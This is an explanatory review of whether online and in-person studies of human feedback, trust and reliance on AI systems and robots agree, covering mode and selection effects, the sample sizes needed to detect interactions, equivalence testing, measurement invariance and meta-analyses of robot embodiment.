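# Do remote and in-person studies of human feedback to AI systems reach the same conclusions?

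## What changes when a study of human feedback moves online?

Human feedback is any signal a person gives an AI system about its behaviour, such as pressing the thumbs-down button under a chatbot's answer, choosing the better of two summaries, or showing a robot how to fold a towel. Researchers study how people give feedback, and how far they believe and follow the systems, both remotely and in person. Participants in a remote study take part from elsewhere, usually through a web browser. In an in-person study, they come to a place the researchers run or meet the system where it operates. Many remote participants are crowdworkers, people recruited and paid through online task platforms such as Prolific or Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk). Researchers do not yet know how much of what they have learned from crowdworkers holds for people in the same room as the system.

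### Feedback, correction, trust and reliance

Developers collect human feedback because much of what they want from a system is hard to state as rules. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people typically compare two outputs and pick the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns from those choices to predict what people will prefer, and developers train the system to score well on its predictions. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, regard such comparisons as a very limited form of feedback. One of their running examples is a household robot that has to learn where its new owners like things put away, partly by watching them and listening to their comments. Any distortion in the feedback passes into the reward model and from there into the system. If people rate a robot more kindly on video than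 they would in their own kitchen, developers who train on the video ratings will get a robot fitted to how people judge it on video rather than at home.

A correction is feedback that changes what a system is doing or specifies what it should have done, such as telling a smart speaker "no, the kitchen light". In the formal version in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025), a person sees a stretch of imperfect behaviour, ξ, and supplies a change, Δξ, such that ξ + Δξ is better than ξ. The person can do this by naming a better action or, if a robot is within reach, by pushing it into the right position. Safety researchers care about corrections because they are one of the ordinary ways people keep control of a system that is going wrong.

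Trust is a person's belief that a system will serve them well when something is at risk. A driver who trusts a parking assistant expects it to stop short of the wall. According to *To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures* (2024), the definition AI researchers use most comes from earlier work on automation and includes uncertainty and vulnerability. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) concludes from the same idea that asking users whether they trust a model on a trivial task does not measure trust if they risk nothing. Applied strictly, that would rule out many online questionnaires and some laboratory ones.

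Reliance is acting on a system's advice or guidance, whether or not the person says they trust it. Someone who takes the turn a navigation app suggests, while saying it is probably wrong, relies on the app without much trust. In the interviews and think-aloud sessions behind *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students trusted human experts more than AI but relied on AI more, because AI was socially easier to approach. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) divides bad reliance into over-reliance, which is accepting incorrect advice, and under-reliance, which is rejecting correct advice. Over-reliance is more worrying for anyone who hopes that a human checker will catch an AI system's mistakes.

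### From a paragraph of text to a robot in the street

Researchers in human-robot interaction (HRI) use several substitutes for a robot in the room. The least like a real encounter is the text vignette, a short written scene followed by questions, sometimes with a photograph. Video adds movement and often sound. In *Vid2Real HRI*, Hauser, Chan and colleagues (2024) showed 385 people online a first-person film of meeting a robot that needed help to get through an exterior door, then had 26 people meet the robot in the real world. An interactive browser simulation gives the participant something to do, such as steering a drawn robot or overriding its choices.

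Virtual reality shows participants a life-sized robot through a headset, usually in a laboratory. In *A Decade of Human–Robot Interaction Through Immersive Lenses*, Helgert, Straßmann and Eimler (2026) reviewed 33 studies of social robots in virtual, augmented or mixed reality. Researchers ran 29 of them in laboratories, and in 15 the participants did not interact with the robot.

A live video link connects the participant to a real robot somewhere else. Gittens, in *Remote-HRI* (2021), had seven men give nine commands to a small companion robot, both over a video call and in person in an open courtyard. One command was to stroke the robot's head, which a moderator did on the participant's behalf. Attitudes to the robot looked the same in both settings, but working over video took more effort and caused more frustration. Seven people from one computer science group are too few to establish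 that attitudes match. The in-person sessions were also more limited than usual because pandemic rules kept everyone two metres from the robot and forbade touching it.

Studies that use a physical robot, either in a laboratory or at work in a public place, come closest to real use. A public place includes conditions that a laboratory keeps out. *Legible and Intuitive Multi-modal Robot State and Intent Communication* (2026) treats tests in public spaces as necessary because background sound and divided attention can make a robot's signals harder to read.

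| Format | Machine in the same space? | Can the participant affect it? | Researcher watching? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text vignette | No | No | Rarely |
| Video | No | No | Rarely |
| Browser simulation | No | Yes, by mouse and keyboard | Rarely |
| Virtual reality in a laboratory | No | Sometimes | Yes |
| Live video link | No | By voice, or through a moderator | Usually, over the link |
| Physical robot in a laboratory | Yes | Usually, sometimes by hand | Yes |
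| Public place | Yes | Usually | Often, from a distance |

The order is only rough, because a more interactive format isn't always more realistic. *Too good to be true* (Lebrun, Vonasch and Bartneck, 2024) describes an existing scheme that scores formats separately for fidelity (how much detail the participant gets) and interactivity (how far the robot responds). Text and photographs score low on both, and a live encounter scores high on both. A robot that a person secretly controls scores high on interactivity but only middling on fidelity.

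### Why a raw difference has no single cause

Moving a robot study online removes co-presence, meaning that the participant and the physical robot share the same space at the same time. Participants usually can't act on the robot either, and they have no glass on the table that it might break. Other changes aren't specific to robots. Different people sign up, and they are paid through a platform instead of earning course credit. No researcher is in the room with them, and they may have a small screen, the sound off, a television on, or somebody talking to them.

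Suppose a company builds a robot that clears dinner tables. In a university laboratory, students sit at the table while it works and rate their trust in it at 4.6 out of 7 on average. Online, crowdworkers watch a video of the robot clearing the same table and give it an average of 5.2. Several differences between the studies could explain the gap. The crowdworkers may have rated the robot higher because its arm never passed close to their faces, or because they couldn't take a plate back and so never noticed when they would have wanted to. They may also be older than the students or more eager to please whoever is paying them, or they may have been looking at their phones when the robot wobbled.

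A third group would narrow things down. Suppose the company picks some of the students at random and sends them the video to watch at home. If they average 5.1, most of the gap opens up when the same sort of people change setting. If they average 4.7, most of it lies between students and crowdworkers. The raw gap is the sum of two parts:

(online crowdworkers − in-person students) = (online students − in-person students) + (online crowdworkers − online students)

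The difference between the two groups of students is a mode effect, which comes from the way a study is delivered when the participants are held the same. The difference between crowdworkers and students who both watched online is a selection effect, which comes from different people taking part. These effects can have opposite signs, so two large effects may cancel and leave no overall difference. The mode effect also combines several changes, since the students at home lost the robot, the experimenter and the quiet room. Showing the video to another group of students in the laboratory would isolate the effect of the robot's absence.

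Online and in-person versions of a study can differ in several ways at once. Lebrun and colleagues tested whether people would accept a cookie from a robot, with or without two dollars attached. In the online version, 481 Prolific users in the United States saw a photograph. The in-person version used a physical robot. The two versions therefore differed in the robot's physical presence, the setting and the source of participants.

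Research outside robotics has separated some of these effects. In *Is There a Cost to Convenience?*, Clifford and Jerit (2014) randomly assigned 435 politics students, all of whom had signed up for a laboratory session, to complete a questionnaire in the laboratory or online, so any difference between the groups is due almost entirely to the setting. The two groups did about equally well on most attention checks, but the online students reported far more distraction. For example, 21% said they talked to another person during the questionnaire, against 2% in the laboratory. The online students also scored higher on eight questions about current events (6.4 against 5.9), which Clifford and Jerit attribute to looking up the answers. This is a problem for studies of AI advice, because a participant who can check the right answer elsewhere will look like a careful judge of the AI.

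Uittenhove, Jeanneret and Vergauwe (2023), in *From Lab-Testing to Web-Testing in Cognitive Research*, added crowdworkers to the comparison by giving the same memory task to four groups. The data passed every quality check for 87.6% of students in a laboratory, 72.6% of students online, 71.3% of Prolific users and 34.7% of MTurk users. The 15-point gap between the two student groups could be chance, because the laboratory group had only 40 people. Prolific users did almost as well as the online students, while the share for MTurk users was 38 points lower than for the online students.

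One of the separate checks did show a clear mode effect. Near the end, participants had to keep saying "mamma mia" aloud, which should make letters harder to remember. After Uittenhove and colleagues removed anomalous data, every remaining laboratory student showed the expected drop in recall, but 16.2% of the online students did not, probably because some of them didn't say the phrase when nobody could hear. This shows that "online participants" is too broad a category to have one effect, although a memory task cannot show how people treat a robot.

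### Why researchers went remote, and what they dispute

Lionel Robert, a robotics professor at the University of Michigan, told Hindi (2026) in *Do robots need bodies?* that the standard reasons for using a virtual robot are cost, safety and sample size. Many laboratories do not own a robot. Crowdsourcing is also fast, and every participant sees the same thing, whereas a physical robot may crash halfway through a session. But the platforms have limits too. Lebrun and colleagues chose a photograph over a video partly because studies that required sound seemed to recruit slowly. One such study on Prolific had gained five participants in two days.

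After laboratories closed in 2020, online work was for a time practically the only way to run a human-robot interaction study, according to *Detecting The Corruption Of Online Questionnaires By Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Online research also grew in psychology, where Uittenhove and colleagues found that an average of 5,167 papers a year mentioned Mechanical Turk between 2014 and 2019, and about 13,000 a year in 2020 and 2021.

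Online recruitment could also give robot research the more varied participants it has lacked. Seaborn, Barbareschi and Chandra (2023), in *Not Only WEIRD but "Uncanny"?*, reviewed 827 studies from the field's main conference between 2006 and 2022 and found that participants tended to come from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies.

Advocates of in-person studies cite the embodiment hypothesis, which holds that a robot's physical presence changes how people respond to it. A body gives a robot more ways to communicate, such as distance, gaze and gesture, and *Embodiment in Socially Interactive Robots* (2019) cites evidence that people find embodied robots more trustworthy and helpful than disembodied agents. Video also removes motor noise and the feeling of having a machine nearby. Esterwood, Guan and colleagues (2025) raise another concern in *Virtually the Same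 or Realistically Different?* Researchers validated many of the field's questionnaires in online studies, so if people respond differently to robots on screens, laboratory studies that use the same questionnaires could also be flawed.

Defenders of remote work reply that results usually differ little from those of comparable in-person studies. *Critical Insights about Robots for Mental Wellbeing* (2025) cites earlier work for this view and uses it to support therapy-style conversations with robots over video calls. Video suits this use well because such a robot mostly talks. Robert thinks the choice should depend on the task. Studies of handing over objects, moving through shared space or anything involving physical risk may need a real robot, while a screen may be enough for studying persuasion or spoken cues. This seems the most sensible of the three positions, though Robert concedes that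 "we really do not know yet" which studies need a real robot. Even if average ratings matched online and in person, the effect of, say, a robot's apology might still differ.

### When the product lives on a screen

Much of this argument does not apply to chatbots, which have no body for a remote study to leave out. A person typing at home sees everything a laboratory visitor would. A browser study may even be closer to ordinary use than a laboratory booth with an experimenter next door. Researchers can also study real conversations, as in *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), although such records show what users typed next and reveal little about what they believed or later did.

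A remote chatbot study can still lack participants who have relevant expertise and something at stake. Raees and Papangelis examined 22 studies that measured whether people rely on AI advice when they should. Twenty used lay people or crowdworkers, the average study had about 309 participants, and many set tasks unrelated to the participants' expertise. Seven used a simulated AI. A nurse or loan officer who uses such a system at work would recognise the screen, but has training that most of these participants lacked and faces consequences that they did not. For text systems, then, the most important differences are often in who takes part and what they have at stake, and bringing the same crowdworkers into a laboratory would change neither. A newer concern is that a person may not have written the online answers at all.

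## What would count as the same conclusion?

Suppose an online study finds that people trust a robot more after it apologises for a mistake. An in-person study also finds that the apology increases trust, but its participants trusted the robot more from the start than the online participants did. The studies agree if only the effect of the apology has to match, but not if the level of trust has to match too.

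Economists have similarly argued about whether laboratory experiments predict behaviour in ordinary life, but they lacked a common standard for settling the question. Coppock and Green (2015), in *Assessing the Correspondence between Experimental Results Obtained in the Lab and Field*, describe two prominent reviews that reached opposite conclusions. In the review that found agreement, Colin Camerer counted one pair of studies as agreeing because the effects had the same sign, another because the estimates were similar in size, and another because of a modest correlation between settings. Steiner, Sheehan and Wong, in *Correspondence Measures for Assessing Replication Success*, applied different standards to the same set of psychology replications to show how much the result depends on the standard.

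### Equal levels, equal effects or the same direction

The strictest standard is equal levels, where a level is a measure's average in one setting, such as mean trust online. The online and in-person averages must match both with and without the apology. This standard matters when someone will use the number itself, such as a developer who trains a reward model on ratings or won't release a robot that scores below 5 out of 7. A meta-analysis of whether people rate physical robots higher than virtual ones also compares levels.

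A looser standard requires only equal treatment effects. A treatment effect is the difference an experimental change makes within one setting, here trust with an apology minus trust without one. In-person participants could give higher ratings than remote ones and the studies would still agree, as long as the apology changed trust by the same amount in both settings. The loosest standard requires only that the effects have the same direction or, with several options, that the options rank in the same order. This is enough for a designer choosing between an apology and silence. Slough and Tyson (2025), in *Sign-Congruence, External Validity, and Replication*, formally define agreement in size and agreement in direction, and note that social science theories mostly predict only a direction.

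The three standards correspond to different parts of a simple model:

Y = a + b·setting + c·treatment + d·(setting × treatment)

Y is the average trust rating. Setting is 0 in person and 1 online, and treatment is 0 without an apology and 1 with one. Their product is 1 only for online participants who get the apology, so d is the apology's effect online minus its effect in person. Statisticians call this difference the interaction. The table illustrates the model with invented numbers for trust on a 7-point scale.

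| | No apology | Apology | Effect of the apology |
|---|---|---|---|
| In person | a = 5.0 | a + c = 5.7 | c = 0.7 |
| Online | a + b = 4.0 | a + b + c + d = 4.8 | c + d = 0.8 |

Remote and in-person studies find equal levels only if b and d are both zero. They find equal effects if d is zero, whatever b is, and effects in the same direction if c and c + d have the same sign. In this example, b is −1.0, so the levels differ, but d is only 0.1, so the effects nearly match.

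Two studies can agree on the direction of an effect but differ greatly on its size. For example, an apology might add 0.8 online and only 0.05 in person. The studies can also disagree about which option is best, even when every option helps in both. If an explanation adds 0.5 in both settings, and an apology adds 0.8 online but 0.3 in person, a designer would choose the apology after the online study and the explanation after the in-person one.

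Coppock and Green examined whether effects ranked in the same order in the laboratory and the field, using 12 studies with parallel experiments in both settings. The orders were similar, with a rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean exactly the same order. A rank correlation can be perfect even if every laboratory effect is twice as large as its field counterpart. They also warn that researchers choose which comparisons to make and report, which may distort the correlation.

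### How precise the comparison is

Suppose each of the four cells in the invented example has 40 people, whose ratings have a standard deviation of 1.2. Each treatment effect is a difference between two averages, so its standard error (the typical size of its chance error) is √(1.2²/40 + 1.2²/40), or about 0.27. The estimate of d involves all four averages and has a standard error of √(4 × 1.2²/40), or about 0.38. The 95% interval for d is 0.1 ± 1.96 × 0.38, or about −0.64 to 0.84.

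The top of that interval is larger than the online effect, so researchers couldn't rule out from the comparison alone that the apology works online but does nothing in person. They can rule that out from the in-person ratings, because the interval for the in-person effect is entirely above zero, from 0.17 to 1.23. But the apology could still be half as effective in person as online, or twice as effective.

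The same problem affects the study by Hauser and colleagues of a robot that needs help with a door. In one version the robot simply waited, and in another it turned its head towards the person and asked for help. Asking raised ratings of the robot's social intelligence from 3.15 to 3.83 online and from 3.43 to 3.95 in person, effects of 0.68 and 0.52. However, each in-person group had only 13 people, and the published standard deviations imply a 95% interval of roughly −0.4 to 0.7 for the online effect minus the in-person effect. The effect was in the same direction in both studies, but it could be much smaller in person than online.

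### Why interactions take so many people

If a first online study gives the apology to half of its N participants, and their ratings have standard deviation σ, the standard error of the apology's effect is √(σ²/(N/2) + σ²/(N/2)) = 2σ/√N. A follow-up study varies both the apology and the setting, with M participants split equally among the four combinations. The standard error of the interaction is then √(4 × σ²/(M/4)) = 4σ/√M, which is twice as large for the same number of participants.

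Now suppose the apology works half as well in person, so the interaction is half the size of the original effect. To have the same chance of detecting it, researchers need a standard error that is also half the original one:

4σ/√M = ½ × 2σ/√N, so √M = 4√N and M = 16N

The statistician Andrew Gelman derives the same factor in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023). In Gelman's version, a study with an 80% chance of detecting the average effect across two groups has a 10% chance of detecting an interaction half that size.

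More generally, if a share k of the effect disappears in the new setting, M = 4N/k². Data Colada, a blog about research methods, covers the cases where the effect disappears or falls by 70%. The last column below applies the formula to the invented example's 80-person online study, which would have had about an 85% chance of detecting an effect of 0.8.

| Share of the effect lost in person | Crossed study relative to the first | Total people if the first study had 80 |
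|---|---|---|
| All of it | 4 times | 320 |
| 70% | About 8 times | About 650 |
| Half | 16 times | 1,280 |
| A quarter | 64 times | 5,120 |

A study that is too small to detect an interaction reliably also tends to overestimate its size when the result is significant. With 160 people, the invented study would have only about an 18% chance of detecting a fall in the effect from 0.8 to 0.4. The estimated fall would have to be at least 0.74 to reach significance, almost twice the true fall of 0.4.

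Adding cheap online participants can't make up for a small in-person sample, because it doesn't reduce the chance error in the in-person effect. Even with an unlimited online sample, researchers would need about 160 people in each in-person cell to have an 85% chance of detecting that fall.

### Two ways to misread a significance test

Some researchers compare p-values instead of testing the interaction. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there were no true effect, and researchers usually call a result significant when it is below 0.05. Suppose the in-person effect in the example had been 0.5 instead of 0.7. The online and in-person effects would differ by only 0.3, with a standard error of 0.38, and chance alone often produces a difference that large. But the p-value would be about 0.06 in person and about 0.003 online, so a researcher who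 compared only p-values would conclude, without good evidence, that apologies work online but not in person.

Chance can produce much wider gaps between p-values. In *It’s not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019), Gelman compares p = 0.2, which almost nobody counts as evidence, with p = 0.005, which most researchers consider very strong. These p-values correspond to estimates 1.3 and 2.8 standard errors from zero. If the estimates came from two identical experiments, the difference between them would be only about 1.1 times its own standard error. Data Colada suspects that mistaking such gaps for real differences is one reason so many small studies seem to have found interactions.

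Conversely, the lack of a significant difference between settings does not show that their results are the same. A study with ten people per cell would rarely detect a difference even if a large one existed. If a nonsignificant difference counted as agreement, the smallest and noisiest studies would appear to provide the best evidence that online research is reliable.

### Testing whether results are close enough

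To support a claim that two results are the same, researchers need an equivalence test, which checks whether the difference between them is smaller than a margin fixed in advance. The psychologist Daniël Lakens explains the usual method in *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses*. If the margin is Δ, the researcher runs one test of whether the difference is above −Δ and another of whether it is below Δ, and both must be significant. At the 5% level, this is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between −Δ and Δ. Counsell and Cribbie developed equivalence tests for comparing two regression coefficients, such as the effects of an apology in remote and in-person studies.

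Suppose the researchers in the invented example would care about losing half of the online effect, so they set a margin of 0.4 points. The 90% interval for d runs from −0.52 to 0.72. It includes zero and extends past the margin on both sides, so they can claim neither a difference nor equivalence. If the estimate stayed at 0.1, about 175 people per cell, or 700 in all, would bring the interval inside the margin.

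In *Assessing the Correspondence of Results in Replication Studies*, Steiner and Wong (2019) recommend combining the ordinary test for a difference with an equivalence test, which gives four possible outcomes.

| | Equivalence test significant | Equivalence test not significant |
|---|---|---|
| **Difference test significant** | Trivial difference | Difference |
| **Difference test not significant** | Equivalence | Indeterminate |

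The outcome can change with sample size alone. Lakens gives an example where the average mood of two groups differs by 0.32 points and the margin is 0.5. With 15 people per group, the result is indeterminate. With 200 per group and the same averages, both tests are significant, so the difference is real but smaller than the researchers care about. Steiner and Wong expect that many past replications would be indeterminate.

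The choice of margin then matters a great deal, because almost any two studies count as equivalent if it is wide enough. Researchers can base the margin on how large a change must be for people to notice it. In a study that Lakens describes, people who said their mood had changed "a little" over several days had scores that changed by 0.26 to 0.28 points on a five-point questionnaire, so a margin of 0.3 points would be reasonable there. Researchers could do the same for trust by asking people after a second encounter whether they trust the robot a little more than before.

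Another approach weighs benefits against effort, for example by finding the smallest gain in trust that would justify the work of programming an apology. This seems the best choice for research meant to guide developers, because two results then count as the same if they would lead developers to the same decision.

When researchers have neither kind of information, they can use the "small telescopes" approach, which sets the threshold at the effect the original study had only a 33% chance of detecting. For the 80-person online study, that is about 0.41 points. An in-person replication showing that the effect was reliably below 0.41 points would contradict the online finding, because the online study was too small to detect such an effect with any confidence.

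The results of separate studies also vary by more than chance would produce, which statisticians call heterogeneity. *Replicability* (2025) therefore recommends testing the difference between an original study and its replication against a threshold of relevance, rather than testing for exactly zero difference. Heterogeneity also limits what a single pair of studies can establish, because two laboratories running the same in-person study might get results that differ as much as those of an online and an in-person study.

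### When the same question measures different things

These calculations assume that a trust score of 5 means the same thing in both settings. This requires measurement invariance, which means that people with equal trust give the same answers on average, whichever group they are in. That could easily fail here. Someone who has watched a 30-second clip can judge a robot's reliability only from the clip, while someone who has spent 20 minutes beside it may remember that it hesitated twice. If they are asked whether they would feel safe near the robot, the video viewer has to imagine what the visitor felt.

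A common model treats each answer as τ + λT plus random error, where T is the person's actual trust, τ is the score's starting point, and λ is how strongly the answer responds to trust. If only τ differs between settings, perhaps because people are more polite with a researcher in the room, researchers can compare treatment effects but not average scores, because τ cancels out when they subtract one group's average from another's within a setting. If λ differs, effect sizes aren't comparable either. An apology that raised actual trust equally in both settings would look 30% weaker online if λ were 0.7 there and 1 in person. The effect would still have the same direction in both settings as long as λ is positive in both.

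Researchers can check part of this by testing whether questionnaire items relate to one another in the same way in the remote and in-person groups. They also need to check whether scores start too close to the top of the scale to show an increase of the same size. If in-person trust starts at 6.5 out of 7, an apology can't raise it by 0.8.

Studies that measure behaviour have the same problem, because what they record as behaviour may differ between settings too. Hauser and colleagues asked online participants to rate, from 1 to 5, how well the person in the video represented what they would have done. The average rating was 3.37 when the robot waited and 4.38 when it turned and asked. In person, a camera recorded whether people opened the door. Of 13 people in each condition, 1 opened it when the robot waited and 11 did when it asked. The effect is in the same direction in both settings,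 but nobody can tell whether it is the same size, because one measure is a rating and the other is a count of opened doors.

Slough and Tyson call studies harmonised when they make the same comparison and measure the outcome the same way. If studies aren't harmonised, their results may differ because of their designs instead of their settings. Running more studies doesn't solve the problem, because it reduces random error but magnifies the influence of design differences.

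### A design that separates the causes

The cleanest design randomly assigns people from one pool to a setting and, within each setting, to an apology or no apology. Random assignment to settings removes selection effects, so b and d reflect only mode effects. Researchers can estimate d because each setting includes both treatments.

Political scientists have come close to this design. Jerit, Barabas and Clifford (2013), in *Comparing Contemporaneous Laboratory and Field Experiments on Media Effects*, randomly assigned registered voters in one city to a laboratory or a field experiment with newspaper material, and found significantly larger treatment effects in the laboratory. It was the only study in Coppock and Green's review that attempted random assignment to settings. But people don't always turn up where researchers assign them, so different kinds of voters may have taken part in the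 two versions, as Coppock and Green point out. Clifford and Jerit reduced this risk by assigning only students who had already signed up for a laboratory session.

Economists have run similar comparisons with games played for money. Hergueux and Jacquemet (2015), in *Social preferences in the online laboratory*, kept the participant pool, stakes and screen interface the same online and in the laboratory. Prissé and Jorrat (2022), in *Lab vs online experiments*, also assigned people at random to the two settings. *Eager beavers v lazy slugs* concludes that such studies generally find only minor differences, in varying directions. Hergueux and Jacquemet's online participants behaved slightly more generously, while Prissé and Jorrat's were somewhat more likely to give a charity nothing. These are differences in levels of generosity, in games that look the same on any screen, so we can learn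 little from them about the effect of a robot's presence.

A robot study could test the robot with and without the apology in each of the four groups from the table-clearing example: local volunteers who meet the robot, volunteers who watch a video of it in the laboratory, volunteers who watch the video at home, and crowdworkers who watch it at home.

| Groups whose treatment effects researchers compare | What differs between them |
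|---|---|
| Volunteers with the robot and volunteers with the video, both in the laboratory | The robot's physical presence |
| Volunteers with the video in the laboratory and at home | The researcher, the room and the equipment |
| Volunteers and crowdworkers, both with the video at home | Who takes part |

Each row of the table tests an interaction. Each of the eight cells would need 320 people to give an 85% chance of detecting a fall in the apology's effect from 0.8 to 0.4 in any one row. The two cells with a physical robot would take 640 half-hour sessions, or 320 hours of robot time.

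## Do people judge and treat a robot the same way on a screen and in the room?

The embodiment hypothesis goes back to thinkers such as Maurice Merleau-Ponty and George Lakoff, who argued that having a body shapes how people perceive, think and speak. In robotics, it concerns how a robot's body affects the people who interact with it. According to *Embodiment in Socially Interactive Robots*, a physical body can make people more engaged with a robot and help them enjoy the interaction. The cognitive scientist Tom Ziemke distinguishes this physical embodiment from functional embodiment, which covers what a robot can do and how it behaves. If behaviour matters as much as a body, people might respond to a video of a capable robot much as they would to the same robot in the room.

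Most tests of the hypothesis compare levels, not treatment effects.

### What the pooled averages rule out

Esterwood and colleagues searched four databases in 2024 for studies that compared a physical robot with a version on a screen or in virtual reality on the same outcome. They excluded studies in which the two robots were drastically different or nobody interacted with a robot directly. Of 77 relevant publications, 12 reported enough data on anthropomorphism (how human-like the robot seems), 12 on social presence (how much people experience it as a real social actor) and 10 on engagement (how much they want to keep interacting with it). The paper's total of 34 studies is the sum of these counts, so a study that measured two outcomes may count twice. The studies were small, averaging 41 to 63 participants depending on the outcome.

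For each study, Esterwood and colleagues expressed the difference as a correlation, r, between the type of robot and the score. They corrected each correlation for unreliable questionnaires, which make differences look smaller than they are, then removed outliers and averaged the rest. A negative r presumably means the virtual robot scored lower. The fourth column below gives each interval in standard deviations, converted with d = 2r/√(1 − r²), which assumes groups of equal size.

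| Outcome | Studies after removing outliers | Average r (95% interval) | Interval in standard deviations | I² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropomorphism | 11 | −0.01 (−0.18 to 0.15) | −0.37 to 0.30 | 64% |
| Social presence | 9 | −0.12 (−0.41 to 0.16) | −0.90 to 0.32 | 79% |
| Engagement | 9 | −0.19 (−0.42 to 0.04) | −0.93 to 0.08 | 75% |

None of the average differences between virtual and physical robots is statistically significant, and Esterwood and colleagues conclude that virtual robots are viable alternatives to physical ones. That conclusion is reasonable for average ratings of anthropomorphism, where the confidence interval excludes a difference of more than about 0.4 standard deviations in either direction. But they ran no equivalence test, and the other two outcomes would fail one with a margin of 0.4 standard deviations. On social presence and engagement, the virtual robot could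 be as much as 0.9 standard deviations worse. If ratings on a 7-point scale had a standard deviation of 1.2, that would be more than one point.

The averages also combine screens with virtual reality, which researchers mostly use in laboratories, so the screen results are more relevant to an online study. In the seven studies that compared social presence on a screen and in person, the average r was −0.25 (−0.57 to 0.04), which is about half a standard deviation in favour of the physical robot. The four virtual reality studies averaged almost zero, but the interval, −0.45 to 0.45, is too wide to support much of a conclusion.

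Even a precise average could mislead, because the studies' results vary widely. For social presence, the published variance of the correlations is 0.12, so their standard deviation is about 0.35, nearly three times the size of the average effect. If 79% of that variance reflects real differences between studies rather than chance (the I² estimate), and the true effects follow a bell curve, a quarter of such studies would have a true correlation below about −0.33, which puts the virtual robot at least 0.7 standard deviations behind. Another quarter would have one above 0.09, slightly in the virtual robot's favour. This variation remains even after Esterwood and colleagues removed three of the 12 studies as outliers, although they report that putting those studies back did not significantly change the average.

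The evidence for equal averages is better for acceptance, which includes people's attitudes to a robot, their trust in it and whether they intend to use it. *Physically Present or Virtually Represented*, a meta-analysis of 30 studies with 1,944 participants, found an average correlation of 0.07 between the type of robot and acceptance, with an interval from −0.02 to 0.16. That interval puts the average difference in overall acceptance between −0.04 and 0.32 standard deviations. The averages for separate parts of acceptance, including trust, ranged from −0.13 to 0.16, and none was significant. But the individual studies again disagreed by more than chance would explain.

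### Reviews that favour the physical robot

Earlier reviews reached the opposite conclusion. Jamy Li's survey of 33 experiments, *The benefit of being physically present* (2015), found that robots were more persuasive and made a better impression in the room than on a screen, and that people performed better with them. Li looked at the direction of each experiment's effect, which cannot show how large the advantage is. *Embodiment in Socially Interactive Robots* covered 65 experiments and also found an advantage for physical robots, especially on task performance.

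Many of these experiments compared a physical robot with an animated character, which may look and move differently as well as lacking a body, rather than with a video of the same robot. Mara, Stein and colleagues (2021), in *User Responses to a Humanoid Robot Observed in Real Life, Virtual Reality*, count only four experiments in Li's survey that compared impressions of a humanoid robot in the room and on video. In the larger review, they count six comparisons of a live robot with its own video. The results were inconclusive, with the robot doing better on video in two of the six.

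*A Meta-Analysis on Remote HRI and In-Person HRI* (Liang and Nejat, 2022) avoided this problem by including only studies in which remote participants saw the real robot on a screen. It pooled 14 studies of robots that help people with their health or wellbeing, for example by coaching them through a puzzle or leading exercises. Across all outcomes combined, the robot in the room did 0.76 standard deviations better than the robot on a screen (interval 0.37 to 1.15).

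That figure is probably too high. The smaller studies reported larger effects, which often happens when small studies with disappointing results go unpublished. Results also varied so much between studies (I² = 97.4%) that the average describes hardly any of them. The outcomes combine different kinds of measures, too. The category that Liang and Nejat call efficacy, where the advantage was 0.80, includes how well people did the task, how hard they found it, whether they complied with the robot and how competent they thought it was.

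Across five studies of positive experience, such as enjoyment, Liang and Nejat estimated that the physical robot had an advantage of 1.95 standard deviations, the largest of any category. The interval ran from −1.41 to 5.31, so they found no detectable difference. They suggest that a remote robot may be suitable when the aim is enjoyment, but the studies vary too much to support a recommendation either way.

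The two meta-analyses disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Liang and Nejat's interval for perceptions and attitudes runs from 0.10 to 1.20 standard deviations in favour of the physical robot. If negative correlations in Esterwood and colleagues' results mean lower scores for the virtual robot, their intervals for social presence and engagement include an advantage for the physical robot of up to about 0.9 standard deviations. An advantage of half a standard deviation would fit all these intervals, but not the results for anthropomorphism or overall acceptance. Physical presence may therefore affect how people experience an encounter more than what they think of the robot afterwards.

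A robot's physical presence may also affect what people do more than what they report. Esterwood and colleagues cite a 2023 meta-analysis by Roesler, Manzey and Onnasch, mainly about human-like design, in which physical robots had an advantage on objective outcomes but not on subjective ones. Objective outcomes are what researchers can observe, such as where people look or how long they stay, and subjective outcomes are participants' own reports. Esterwood and colleagues say their results contradict this because they found no significant difference in objective measures of engagement. However, they had only five such studies, and the interval for r ran from −0.61 to 0.26, or from about 1.5 standard deviations worse for the virtual robot to 0.5 better, so Roesler and colleagues could easily be right.

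In 2026, Esterwood, Robert and two colleagues argued in *Science Robotics* that researchers should ask when, where and for whom virtual robots are valid substitutes for physical ones, rather than whether they are. According to Hindi, Robert thinks researchers' failure to find a consistent difference between the two shows that they don't understand why embodiment matters.

The variation among studies supports this change of question, but meta-analyses have not been able to answer the new question. Liang and Nejat compared humanoid robots with other robots, adults with children, and several kinds of activity, and none of these factors explained the variation. *Physically Present or Virtually Represented* found that the field of application and the person's role did not explain it either. These comparisons had very little statistical power. For example, Liang and Nejat's estimate for robots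 that prompt people to do things rests on four studies and has an interval from −0.77 to 2.70. Researchers would learn more from an experiment that varied the task while keeping the robot the same.

### One robot and two tasks

Tsoi, Sterneck and colleagues (2024), in *Influence of Simulation and Interactivity on Human Perceptions of a Robot*, came close to such an experiment. Their wheeled robot carried a laptop that displayed its messages. In the follow task, people walked behind the robot around a room full of obstacles. In the art task, which had a story about stolen paintings, the robot led them to four artworks and asked them to count objects in each. It drove away while they counted and came back when they finished.

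The study had 160 participants in four groups of 40. One group wore chest cameras and met the robot in a laboratory. Another steered an avatar around a simulation of the same laboratory in a web browser. The other two groups watched first-person recordings, one of the laboratory sessions and the other of the simulated sessions. Tsoi and colleagues matched each viewer to one recorded participant, so both judged the same robot behaviour.

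The table gives averages for three measures. Some of these averages are calculated from the published averages for pairs of groups. Social information processing is the robot's apparent ability to recognise what people are doing, feeling and thinking.

| Measure | Met the robot | Watched the real robot | Took part in simulation | Watched the simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competence, art task (1–7) | 5.59 | 5.29 | 5.53 | 5.11 |
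| Social information processing, follow task (1–5) | 2.11 | 2.35 | 2.60 | 2.53 |
| Effort over both tasks (1–7) | 1.98 | 3.05 | 3.53 | 2.83 |

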